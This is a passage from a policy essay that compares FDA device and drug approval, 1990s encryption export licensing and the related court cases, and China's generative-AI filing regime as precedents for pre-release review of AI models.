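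Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the chains of predicates behind all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, going as far back as the public files allowed. They found 400 older devices, 97% of which descended from six products sold before 1976. Mersilene alone had 183 descendants. The median mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations, but a typical new mesh cited a predicate only about four and a half years old, so a reviewer who looked one step back would have seen a recent product.

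Of the 74 meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or material. The new meshes did not necessarily have the same flaws, because a later manufacturer may have changed the faulty part, but it is rarely possible to check this from the public files. Zargar and Carr found no clinical data for any of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants.

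A troubled hip implant is another example. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, found 95 devices in its ancestry. The implant also exposed a second gap, the FDA's delay in moving high-risk devices to the full route. Congress had told the agency in 1990 to finish the move, but it still had not done so in December 2012, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* attributes part of the drift to the lack of a clear definition of "intended use", which let applicants stretch the term and led reviewers to apply it inconsistently.

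### What recalls reveal about the lighter route

A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reviewed the 510(k) route in 2011 and found that a judgement of substantial equivalence generally does not require evidence that a device is safe or effective. It concluded that the route lacked the legal basis to be a reliable safety screen for moderate-risk devices and that no reform could make it one, as Infection Control Today's *FDA Must Invest in New Framework* (2011) reported. The committee wanted a new system that combined clearance before sale with better monitoring afterwards, but the FDA kept the 510(k) route.

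Later studies used recalls, which can be corrections as well as removals from the market, to measure the results. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which serious harm or death was a reasonable possibility. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, 71% involved 510(k) devices and another 7% involved devices exempt from review.

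Those shares are a poor guide to the risk of any one device, because 510(k) devices are so numerous. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers devices from 2008 to 2017, attributes 97.3% of 5,362 recall events to the lighter 510(k) route. But the chance of a recall within nine years was 12.6% for a 510(k) device and 32.0% for one that had gone through premarket approval. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%.

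Full review probably does not make devices more dangerous. Pacemakers and heart valves go through it because their failure can kill, and manufacturers and doctors watch such products closely. A fair test would send similar devices through different review routes, but no such experiment exists.

Comparisons among 510(k) devices avoid some of this problem. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites research finding that 4.3% of cleared devices relied on a predicate under recall at the time. Devices with recalled predicates were also more likely to be recalled themselves. This could be because they inherited flaws from their predicates, or because some types of device are prone to failure, so both older and newer versions are recalled more often.

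The absolute risk is modest for most products. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 were recalled, and only 11 recalls were in the most serious class. Low recall rates may partly reflect a lack of scrutiny. The scoping review describes a random sample of 1,000 510(k) devices, of which only 17.5% had any published research.

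### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA's drug reviews offer unusually good data on how deadlines affect a reviewer's decisions. Until 1992 the agency faced no effective time limit. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA promised to decide 90% of applications within a fixed period, now six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. If the FDA misses the target, the drug still can't be sold, but the agency puts its fee income at risk.

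In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a drug label, compared with 3% of the other drugs.

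The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter agreed that the team had missed four or five warnings, but said the agency's own records had gaps too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs against 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. When he extended the data to 2007, the rates became 20% and 9.7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. The rate was still higher for drugs approved just before deadlines, but the ratio fell from almost five to one to about two to one.

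In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first tested whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as high as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. When Congress shortened the standard deadline from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it.

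The team then looked at the safety of 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, though the second estimate is very imprecise. The team suggested that reviewers under pressure may rush the label and consult outside experts less, but its evidence on consultation was statistically significant in only one of two models.

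In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, disputed the safety result. After correcting what they considered errors and adding other plausible causes, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli also worked on Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues' *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, which found no significant difference in warning rates between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Rushed decisions could still have caused some harm without changing the overall rate, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, who may have improved other reviews.

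Calendar deadlines provide independent support. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges had more reported deaths and hospitalizations, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions, but the evidence that bunched decisions are worse is suggestive but contested, and no study assigned drugs to deadlines at random.

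### Products that stay outside the review

The FDA's authority depends largely on a product's intended use, which officials infer mainly from the manufacturer's claims. The same sensor may need no review in a fitness tracker but require 510(k) clearance in a product for detecting heart disease. Manufacturers can therefore avoid review by changing their claims without changing the hardware.

In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorized medical device. WHOOP replied that the feature was for wellness. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products and moved much closer to WHOOP's view, though the timing does not prove that the company's resistance caused the change. A non-invasive product may now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if the manufacturer offers the figure only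 for wellness. The manufacturer must not present the product as a way to diagnose or treat disease, or as a substitute for an authorized device, and the product must not direct users towards specific treatment.

Software that advises doctors has an exemption of its own, which Congress created in 2016. It applies if the software meets four conditions:

- it does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices;
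- it works with medical information about a patient, or with material such as clinical guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

In 2022, the FDA interpreted the law to treat software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. Under its January 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. Developers now have reason to design products that show the reasoning behind a recommendation, which may be good for patients. They also have reason to describe the recommendation as advice even if busy doctors will simply follow it, which may not be good for patients.

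AI products outside these exemptions go through the ordinary device routes, mostly 510(k). The FDA had authorized more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to its *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025). The consultancy Innolitics counted 295 clearances that year in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). Reviewers examine a particular product for a particular task, such as finding signs of a stroke on a scan, and do not judge general-purpose models as such. A chatbot that its developer does not market for medical use is generally not reviewed, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

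A significant update to a device can require a new application. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan, which states in advance what they will change and how they will test it. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without a new application for each one. These plans work better for foreseeable improvements, such as retraining on more scans, than for new abilities that appear unexpectedly.

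### Four lawsuits over the FDA's gate

Companies seldom sue when the FDA turns down a product. They usually gather more evidence and apply again, and like agencies at OIRA, they expect to face the same reviewers next time. Vanda Pharmaceuticals, an exception, fought the FDA's refusal to approve its sleep drug for jet lag, and in August 2025 an appeals court in Washington set aside the agency's decision to deny the company a hearing. The four cases below did not come from disappointed applicants. They are documented sequences of events, not a statistical sample.

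Patients brought the most direct challenge to the licensing system. The Abigail Alliance took its name from Abigail Burroughs, who died of cancer at 21 after failing to obtain experimental drugs. In 2003 it sued the FDA, claiming that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed phase 1 trials. A panel of the appeals court in Washington agreed in 2006, but the full court reversed that ruling in August 2007. The campaign then moved to legislatures. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients obtain such drugs without the FDA's permission if the manufacturer agrees.

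Opponents of a drug's approval can lose in court because they lack standing. In November 2022, the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine and other anti-abortion groups and doctors challenged the FDA's 2000 approval of the abortion drug mifepristone and its later decisions to make the drug easier to obtain. A federal judge in Texas suspended the approval in April 2023, but the Supreme Court kept the drug available during the appeals. In June 2024, the Court held unanimously that the plaintiffs lacked standing, because they neither used nor prescribed mifepristone and could not show that the FDA's decisions would injure them. It did not decide whether the FDA had reviewed the drug properly. A safety group that challenges the release of an AI model could also lack standing.

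Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses, but the FDA restricts how companies promote those uses. Prosecutors charged Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, after he recommended the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for unapproved conditions, and a jury convicted him. In 2012 a divided appeals court in New York threw out the conviction because, in its view, the government had punished him for truthful speech about a lawful use. The drug company Amarin relied on the Caronia ruling in its own suit and in 2015 won a preliminary injunction that protected its truthful claims about an unapproved use. Companies still need approval to bring a drug to market, but the FDA now has less power to limit their marketing to the uses it has examined.

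Laboratories blocked an expansion of FDA review in court. For decades the FDA had mostly left alone the tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in device requirements for them, and the American Clinical Laboratory Association sued. On 31 March 2025, weeks before the first stage took effect, a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule. He held that these tests are professional services, not devices, so Congress had given the FDA no power over them. The court said the rule would have applied to nearly 80,000 existing tests. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally removed the rule in September 2025.

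The Caronia decision and the laboratories' lawsuit narrowed FDA review without overturning the agency's judgement of any product. The laboratory case is the clearest example of displacement, because the industry challenged the legal basis for review in court before its members had to submit anything. AI regulators that rely on old statutes could face the same problem, since the FDA's long practice did not help it and the judge had no duty to defer to its reading of the law.

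### Why approval can work despite avoidance

The approval requirement has its main effect before a company applies. Companies run controlled trials because the FDA will ask for them, and many promising products fail in those trials. In 2017 the agency described 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that had looked promising in phase 2 but disappointed in phase 3, some because they did not work and some because they did harm. These cases show that early results can mislead even competent developers who have strong reasons to want accurate answers. Because the FDA chose the cases to make its point, they cannot be used to estimate how often large trials identify a bad product.

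Companies also have a commercial reason to seek approval, since insurers pay more readily for an approved drug and doctors trust it. A company that relabels its product as a wellness aid loses much of that revenue because it cannot make medical claims. Avoiding review is therefore most attractive for products of lower risk or value, which are roughly the ones lawmakers meant to treat leniently. Pelvic mesh is a serious counterexample, but the FDA was eventually able to move it to the strict route because it knew who made each product and could order them to stop selling it.

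Requiring approval has benefits, but patients can die while waiting for a useful drug to be approved, as the Abigail Alliance argued. These deaths are harder to see than the injuries from a bad drug. The case for requiring approval is strongest when trials can reveal the important harms and a delay of some months destroys little of the product's value.

### How drugs differ from AI models

Carpenter, who led the deadline studies, and Carson Ezell later compared drug approval with AI regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They doubted that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI, partly because regulators would struggle to define the product and estimate harms that nobody has yet seen.

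A tablet sold ten years after a drug's trial contains the same molecule as the one tested, but a developer may retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions within weeks of release, and customers can adapt it further. Regulators would have to decide which changes need a fresh review. If they required one for every change, they would be overwhelmed. If they accepted claims that a changed model was similar to an approved one, they could recreate the chains of equivalence that brought pelvic mesh to market.

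Drugs also sell for many years, often under patents, so a company can recover the cost of a ten-month review. A review of that length could outlast a frontier model's commercial life.

Finally, drug reviewers and companies broadly agree on what counts as evidence. They can name a disease, choose an outcome such as survival, and compare two groups of patients. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its worst effects may fall on people who never used it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Tests can measure some dangerous abilities, but they cannot sample the behaviour of future attackers the way a trial samples patients. A regulator reviewing AI models would therefore have to rely more on judgement than the FDA does, and would have less data to defend a refusal in court.

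## Export licences for encryption software and gun files

Export controls are a closer precedent for AI models than drug approval, because officials have applied them to software that anyone can copy. In the 1990s Americans needed a government licence to export strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Posting a program on the internet counted as an export because foreigners could download it, so the licence worked as a pre-release review for anyone who wanted to publish online. By 2000 the author of a public program only had to email the government.

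The Commerce Department drew on the same body of export law for its June 2026 order against Anthropic. The sources on the earlier disputes are judgments, regulations and accounts by participants, many of whom opposed the government. They describe a sequence of events but contain no statistics.

### PGP and the printed book

Until 1996 the State Department licensed exports of encryption software, which its Munitions List put alongside tanks and body armour. An exporter who was unsure whether the list covered a product could ask for a ruling. The government worried that if foreign targets used strong encryption, American intelligence agencies could no longer read their messages.

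In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. He rushed the release because a Senate bill contained a non-binding resolution that manufacturers should let the government read encrypted messages, and he feared a ban would follow. PGP soon spread abroad. Zimmermann says in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that the Customs Service investigated him for three years on suspicion of illegal export. Customs officers questioned him at an airport near Washington in November 1994. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why. The case set no precedent, and his lawyer warned in *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end* that exporting such software was still illegal.

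Zimmermann had meanwhile found a legal way to export PGP. The State Department had already cleared a printed textbook that contained encryption code, and Zimmermann (1995) reasoned in *Author's preface to the book* that it would be politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. MIT Press published a book of PGP's entire source code, the text that programmers write, in a typeface that scanners could recognise. A buyer abroad could scan the pages and run the text through a compiler, which turns source code into instructions a computer can execute.

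In January 1995 MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the book needed no licence. After getting no reply, it wrote again, saying it would publish unless the department answered within ten days. At least a year after the first letter, the department had still not replied. Zimmermann heard informally that the agencies involved could not agree.

His company used the same method for a later version, PGP 5.0. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a message to a cryptography mailing list, reports that copies of the source books went legally to Europe in 1997, where about 80 volunteers proofread the scanned text until it compiled. The company avoided the rule by changing the medium, because the rule exempted the same program when it was printed.

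### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 President Clinton moved export licensing of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. He justified the control of source code by its "functional capacity" rather than any information it might convey, in a memorandum (Clinton 1996, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The White House's *Executive Order 13026* gave the same justification and added the Justice Department to the licence reviews. The wording was probably meant for judges, because a federal court in California had ruled earlier that year that source code was speech.

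Under the new rules, officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the Commerce Department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", and the rules allowed no judicial review of the final decision. Encryption also lost exemptions that other software had, including those for programs already public or available from foreign sources. Printed code stayed exempt, although the department reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

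### Three lawsuits over source code

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. A licence to publish is the classic example, because an official can silence an author by refusing it or by failing to answer. Three authors asked the courts to treat the encryption licence as a prior restraint.

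Phil Karn, an engineer, challenged the distinction between paper and disk. In 1994 he asked the State Department about the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which it cleared, and then about a diskette with the same source code, which it classified as a munition. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. The arms export statute barred courts from reviewing what the government placed on the Munitions List, so Karn could not argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that the distinction was arbitrary. He could still raise constitutional claims. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech. He found the rule content-neutral because the government restricted the code to stop foreign targets from hiding their messages,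 not because it objected to any idea in the code.

Courts judge a content-neutral rule under the more lenient *O'Brien* test, which requires the rule to further an important government interest and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code elsewhere, but Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he would not second-guess. After control moved to Commerce, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), and Karn had to apply to Commerce.

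Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce a message to a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein designed Snuffle to turn such a function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for the source code, for instructions in plain English and for his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

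Bernstein won in the trial court, first against the State Department's rules and then against Commerce's. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges agreed with him. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can directly control a machine. Fletcher pointed out that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it. She also thought the argument went too far, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands and that would not strip speech of its protection. Her ruling was narrow, and she accepted that much software expresses nothing.

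Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He argued that exporting encryption code is closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who obtain the code want to keep their messages secret and very few can read the code itself. He thought Bernstein might be entitled to publish his own work, but that this was no reason to strike down the whole rule. The third judge, Myron Bright, sided with Fletcher but conceded that Nelson had a point about the code's function.

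A later order in the same case, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion on 30 September because a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges had voted to rehear the appeal. Lawyers can still use Fletcher's reasoning, but courts don't have to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. It let him export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software. The trial judge ruled for the government because he thought the code was more functional than expressive.

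In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, as programmers do with code. They held that the First Amendment protects source code and that its function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for the restriction. The government must then show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it, though national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The judges left this weighing to the trial court because Commerce had just rewritten the rule.

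### The notification rule of 2000

The White House announced a new encryption policy on 16 September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect on 14 January. Anyone could now post publicly available source code without a licence or a review if they sent the bureau the web address or a copy by the time of posting.

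Many commercial products still needed a technical review, but the default now favoured release. A firm could export to any non-government customer 30 days after the bureau received a complete request, unless the bureau told it otherwise. The bureau could suspend that right if the firm withheld information or if the review was not proceeding "in an appropriate fashion", a phrase vague enough to weaken the deadline. Many sales to foreign governments still required a licence, and exports to embargoed countries remained banned. In 2002 the renamed bureau opened the 30-day route to mass-market products with stronger encryption (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002).

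The new rule also ended the lawsuits. Karn gave up his case as moot and wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". Bernstein continued until October 2003, when a judge dismissed his case after the government said it would no longer try to enforce parts of the regulations, as McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET. Junger complained in a comment published by LinuxSecurity that the government got such cases dismissed by saying it did not intend to enforce the law as written. No appeals court ruling against the licence requirement survived, so *Junger* became the leading decision on code as speech without settling whether the government could require a licence for it.

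### The safeguards of Freedman v. Maryland

A licence for speech can be constitutional if it comes with enough procedural safeguards. The standard test comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision about film censorship. Fletcher's opinion for the Ninth Circuit applied it to the encryption rules, and the last column below extends it to a compulsory licence for AI models.

| Safeguard | Encryption rules of 1996 | What a licence for AI models would need |
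|---|---|---|
| A short, fixed time for the decision | 90 days, but no limit after referral to the President | A deadline that officials could not restart or extend at will |
| Prompt review by a court | No judicial review of the final decision | A fast route to a judge, even where the evidence is classified |
| The government must go to court and prove its case | The applicant had to satisfy officials | Release at the deadline unless the government sought a court order |

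Drug approval would fail the last condition because it puts the burden of proof on the company. A reviewer who could keep restarting the review period, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, would breach the time limit. Notification with a short waiting period would fit the conditions much better. De Mooy's default of release would too, except that *Freedman* would require the government to go to court to block a model.

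Fletcher also let Bernstein challenge the whole licensing system without first applying for a licence, because the rules gave officials unlimited discretion over expression. If courts took the same view of AI models, a developer could challenge the review system in court before submitting anything.

These safeguards would not apply to every review. A voluntary review does not forbid release, so a developer would first have to show that official pressure amounted to a ban. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system for events in a public park needed clear standards and effective judicial review, but not *Freedman*'s full procedure. A government that examined models solely for their ability to break into computers would argue that its review was also content-neutral, but that would be harder to argue if the reviewers also checked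 the models' political opinions.

### Whether an AI model is speech

*Freedman* applies only to speech, and a developer's products differ in how closely they resemble Bernstein's source code. Research papers and training code are text that people write for other people to read. A model's parameters are long lists of numbers that nobody can read as text, so they look more like compiled code, which neither appeals court held to be speech. But researchers exchange and study parameters, and a court might give that some weight. A company that keeps its model on its own servers publishes neither the code nor the parameters, so its claim would depend largely on the model's answers.

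Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI models' answers are speech and that treating them otherwise would be worse, because the government could then decide what AI may tell people. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that a developer expresses itself when it selects training data, tunes the model, writes its standing instructions and filters its output. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a September panel that NetCaucus (2026) transcribed that some of what developers do is expressive, but she rejected both "everything is speech" and "nothing is speech".

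In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*), declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds for minors. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he reasoned that the feeds are not the platforms' own expression because they carry users' speech and reflect users' interests. That reasoning may not apply to chatbots, which compose their answers instead of passing on other people's posts. More rulings are likely, since one tracker cited in FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* lists nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. But those cases concern harm after release, and a judge could decide them without considering prior restraint.

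AI systems that act as well as talk are harder to defend as speech. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* applies the *O'Brien* test to them and warns that the same system can switch between communicating and acting. If a model can find a flaw in a bank's network and exploit it, a government can plausibly claim to be regulating the break-in rather than speech.

The Sixth Circuit's approach fits this mixture best. A court could accept that releasing a model involves some speech and still uphold a review if the government proved that the danger was real and that the rule reduced it. An order that gave no reasons would probably fail that test. The outcome would depend largely on whether the judge insisted on evidence or, like Richey, deferred to the President on national security.

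### Defense Distributed and the gun files

In 2012 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files that let people make working plastic guns or gun parts on 3D printers. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, describes what happened next. In May 2013 the State Department told the group it might have exported technical data without the required authorization. The group took the files down and asked for a ruling, and the department decided its rules covered some of the files. Defense Distributed sued in 2015. Judge Robert Pitman refused a preliminary injunction, and an appeals court upheld his decision.

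Pitman then ordered the two sides to exchange settlement demands, and they signed an agreement on 29 June 2018. On 27 July the department temporarily excluded the files from the Munitions List and approved their release, and in return Defense Distributed dropped its case. The parties never submitted the agreement to the judge, so the files were cleared by private settlement, without the licensing procedure or a ruling on whether they were speech.

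Washington and other states, which were not bound by the settlement, sued within days. A federal judge in Seattle suspended the approval and ruled it unlawful in 2019. In January 2020 the State Department and Commerce issued rules that moved many firearms and their files to Commerce's control. The Seattle court blocked part of that transfer too, but the Ninth Circuit reversed it in 2021, ruling that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The same statutory bar had defeated Karn's administrative claim 25 years earlier.

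Defense Distributed had by then brought a second suit, and it added the State Department as a defendant in November 2020. In March 2023 Pitman dismissed the group's constitutional and administrative claims as moot because the department no longer controlled the files. He did not require the department to prove that it would not resume control, since it had issued the transfer rule ten months before it was added to the suit and had been working on the change since 2015. The group argued that the department still controlled files for fully automatic weapons, but it had never asked for a ruling on any such file, and the Texas court declined to guess the outcome.

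The Commerce Department, which was not a party to the case, had put the disputed files on its own control list. Defense Distributed would have had to start again with a suit against Commerce, nearly eight years after its first suit. A transfer of authority between agencies can therefore end a lawsuit without lifting the restriction.

### Why the encryption licence gave way

No court forced the government to drop the encryption licence. Bernstein's 1997 injunction was on hold during the appeal and never took effect. But the government faced a rehearing it could lose, and Karn (1999), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, reported that a new judge had granted him an evidentiary hearing that February. The exception for public source code then gave the plaintiffs most of what they wanted. The lawsuits probably deserve a good part of the credit for that exception, although the bureau itself cited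 the "open source" approach to software development.

The lawsuits explain much less about commercial products, the subject of most of the 2000 rule. Before 2000 the government had already made exceptions for banks, health care and online merchants, which suggests steady pressure from business. Officials showed drafts of the new rule to selected industry groups, and a later draft was more permissive. After the rule was issued, IBM, Microsoft, Sun and others sent comments to the Bureau of Export Administration. This does not prove that lobbying changed the text, but the public record may understate the lobbying. Fletcher quoted a 1996 National Research Council report in which vendors said they avoided criticizing the export process because they were at the regulators' mercy.

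These companies' best argument was that buyers could get encryption from foreign suppliers. They feared that the European Union would let its own firms export encryption freely, and the Bureau of Export Administration promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage. In July 2000 the White House announced easier exports to the EU and several other countries, and the rule that followed removed the 30-day wait for exports to those countries. Officials had accepted an argument that Judge Richey refused to consider when Karn raised it in court.

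It was clear as soon as PGP spread abroad in 1991 that the control was futile. This weakened the security case for the licence, but the licence lasted until 2000. It still affected software companies, which could not serve foreign customers through anonymous uploads and volunteers with scanners, and so had to apply even when hobbyists did not.

The gun files are a rough check on this ranking. They are as easy to copy as encryption code, and Defense Distributed spent longer in court than Karn, but controls on the files survived. No large industry was losing foreign sales over them. This fits the view that commercial pressure, backed by foreign competition, did most to free encryption products from export controls, while litigation mattered more for public source code. But one case on each side proves little, especially as the public may fear homemade guns more than private email.

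A developer that sells access to a frontier model is much like the software vendors of the 1990s. It has customers and a business to protect, so a licensing requirement can restrain it even while similar models circulate freely. Someone who releases an open-weight model is closer to Zimmermann, because the government cannot get the copies back even if it prosecutes the publisher.

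## China's filing requirement for generative AI services

China has the most developed compulsory review of AI products before public launch. A company that wants to offer its own model to the public must wait for the regulator's approval, so the review works as a licence. Chinese law calls it a filing (*beian*), which sounds like the simple notification that the United States has accepted for public encryption code since 2000.

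The evidence consists of legal texts, guides for applicants, press reports and official counts. The counts cover only products that passed, so they are of little use for studying refusals.

### The Interim Measures of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English translation. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Offering a model to other software through a programming interface (API) also counts.

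Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. The regulator added this exemption after public comments on a stricter draft, according to *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun. A company can therefore train a model, test it and give it to its own staff without filing. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) gives health care, public administration and industrial automation as examples of fields where non-public systems fall outside the rules.

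Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the phrase covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and APIs that users can reach.

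Article 17 does not explicitly require companies to wait for approval. Its filing requirement refers to a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which lets companies file up to ten working days after launch. Companies have to wait because of the security assessment and the separate model filing procedure that officials have built around it. Generative products need both the algorithm filing and the model filing, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

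### Filing a model and registering a product

A guide for local companies, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out six steps for filing a model:

1. The company contacts the CAC's provincial office and gets the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
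4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes the model or the documents in line with the office's feedback and submits again.
6. The national CAC carries out its own document check and technical review. If it approves, the company receives a filing number. If not, the company must start a new filing.

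The documents include a list of blocked keywords, the rules for labelling training data and the questions the company used to test its model. Some of the test accounts must run without the company's extra content filter, so officials can see what the underlying model produces.

If a product directly calls a model that has already passed, the company only needs to register the product with the CAC's local office. It does not have to submit a security assessment report.

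Neither the Measures nor the Guangzhou guide sets a deadline for officials to respond. If officials don't respond, the model stays off the market. A company whose model fails the national review must restart the process.

### The tests in the national standard

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for model filings. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Some of the companies that must meet the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

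The standard names 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting separatism, harming the national image or spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

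The company writes banks of test questions covering these risks and updates them at least once a month. The main tests and pass marks are these:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions that might draw out risky content | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
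| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

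The 90% mark is in the standard's main text, while the other four are in an appendix of reference methods. The main text also tells companies not to use a data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

The third test stops a company from passing by blocking every political topic. Its question bank must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a general-purpose model has to give acceptable answers about them.

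The 90% mark is easier to meet because it applies to the sample as a whole rather than to each risk. The standard requires only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, so a model could fail all 50 on one risk in a bank of 2,000 and still pass this test if it did well on the rest.

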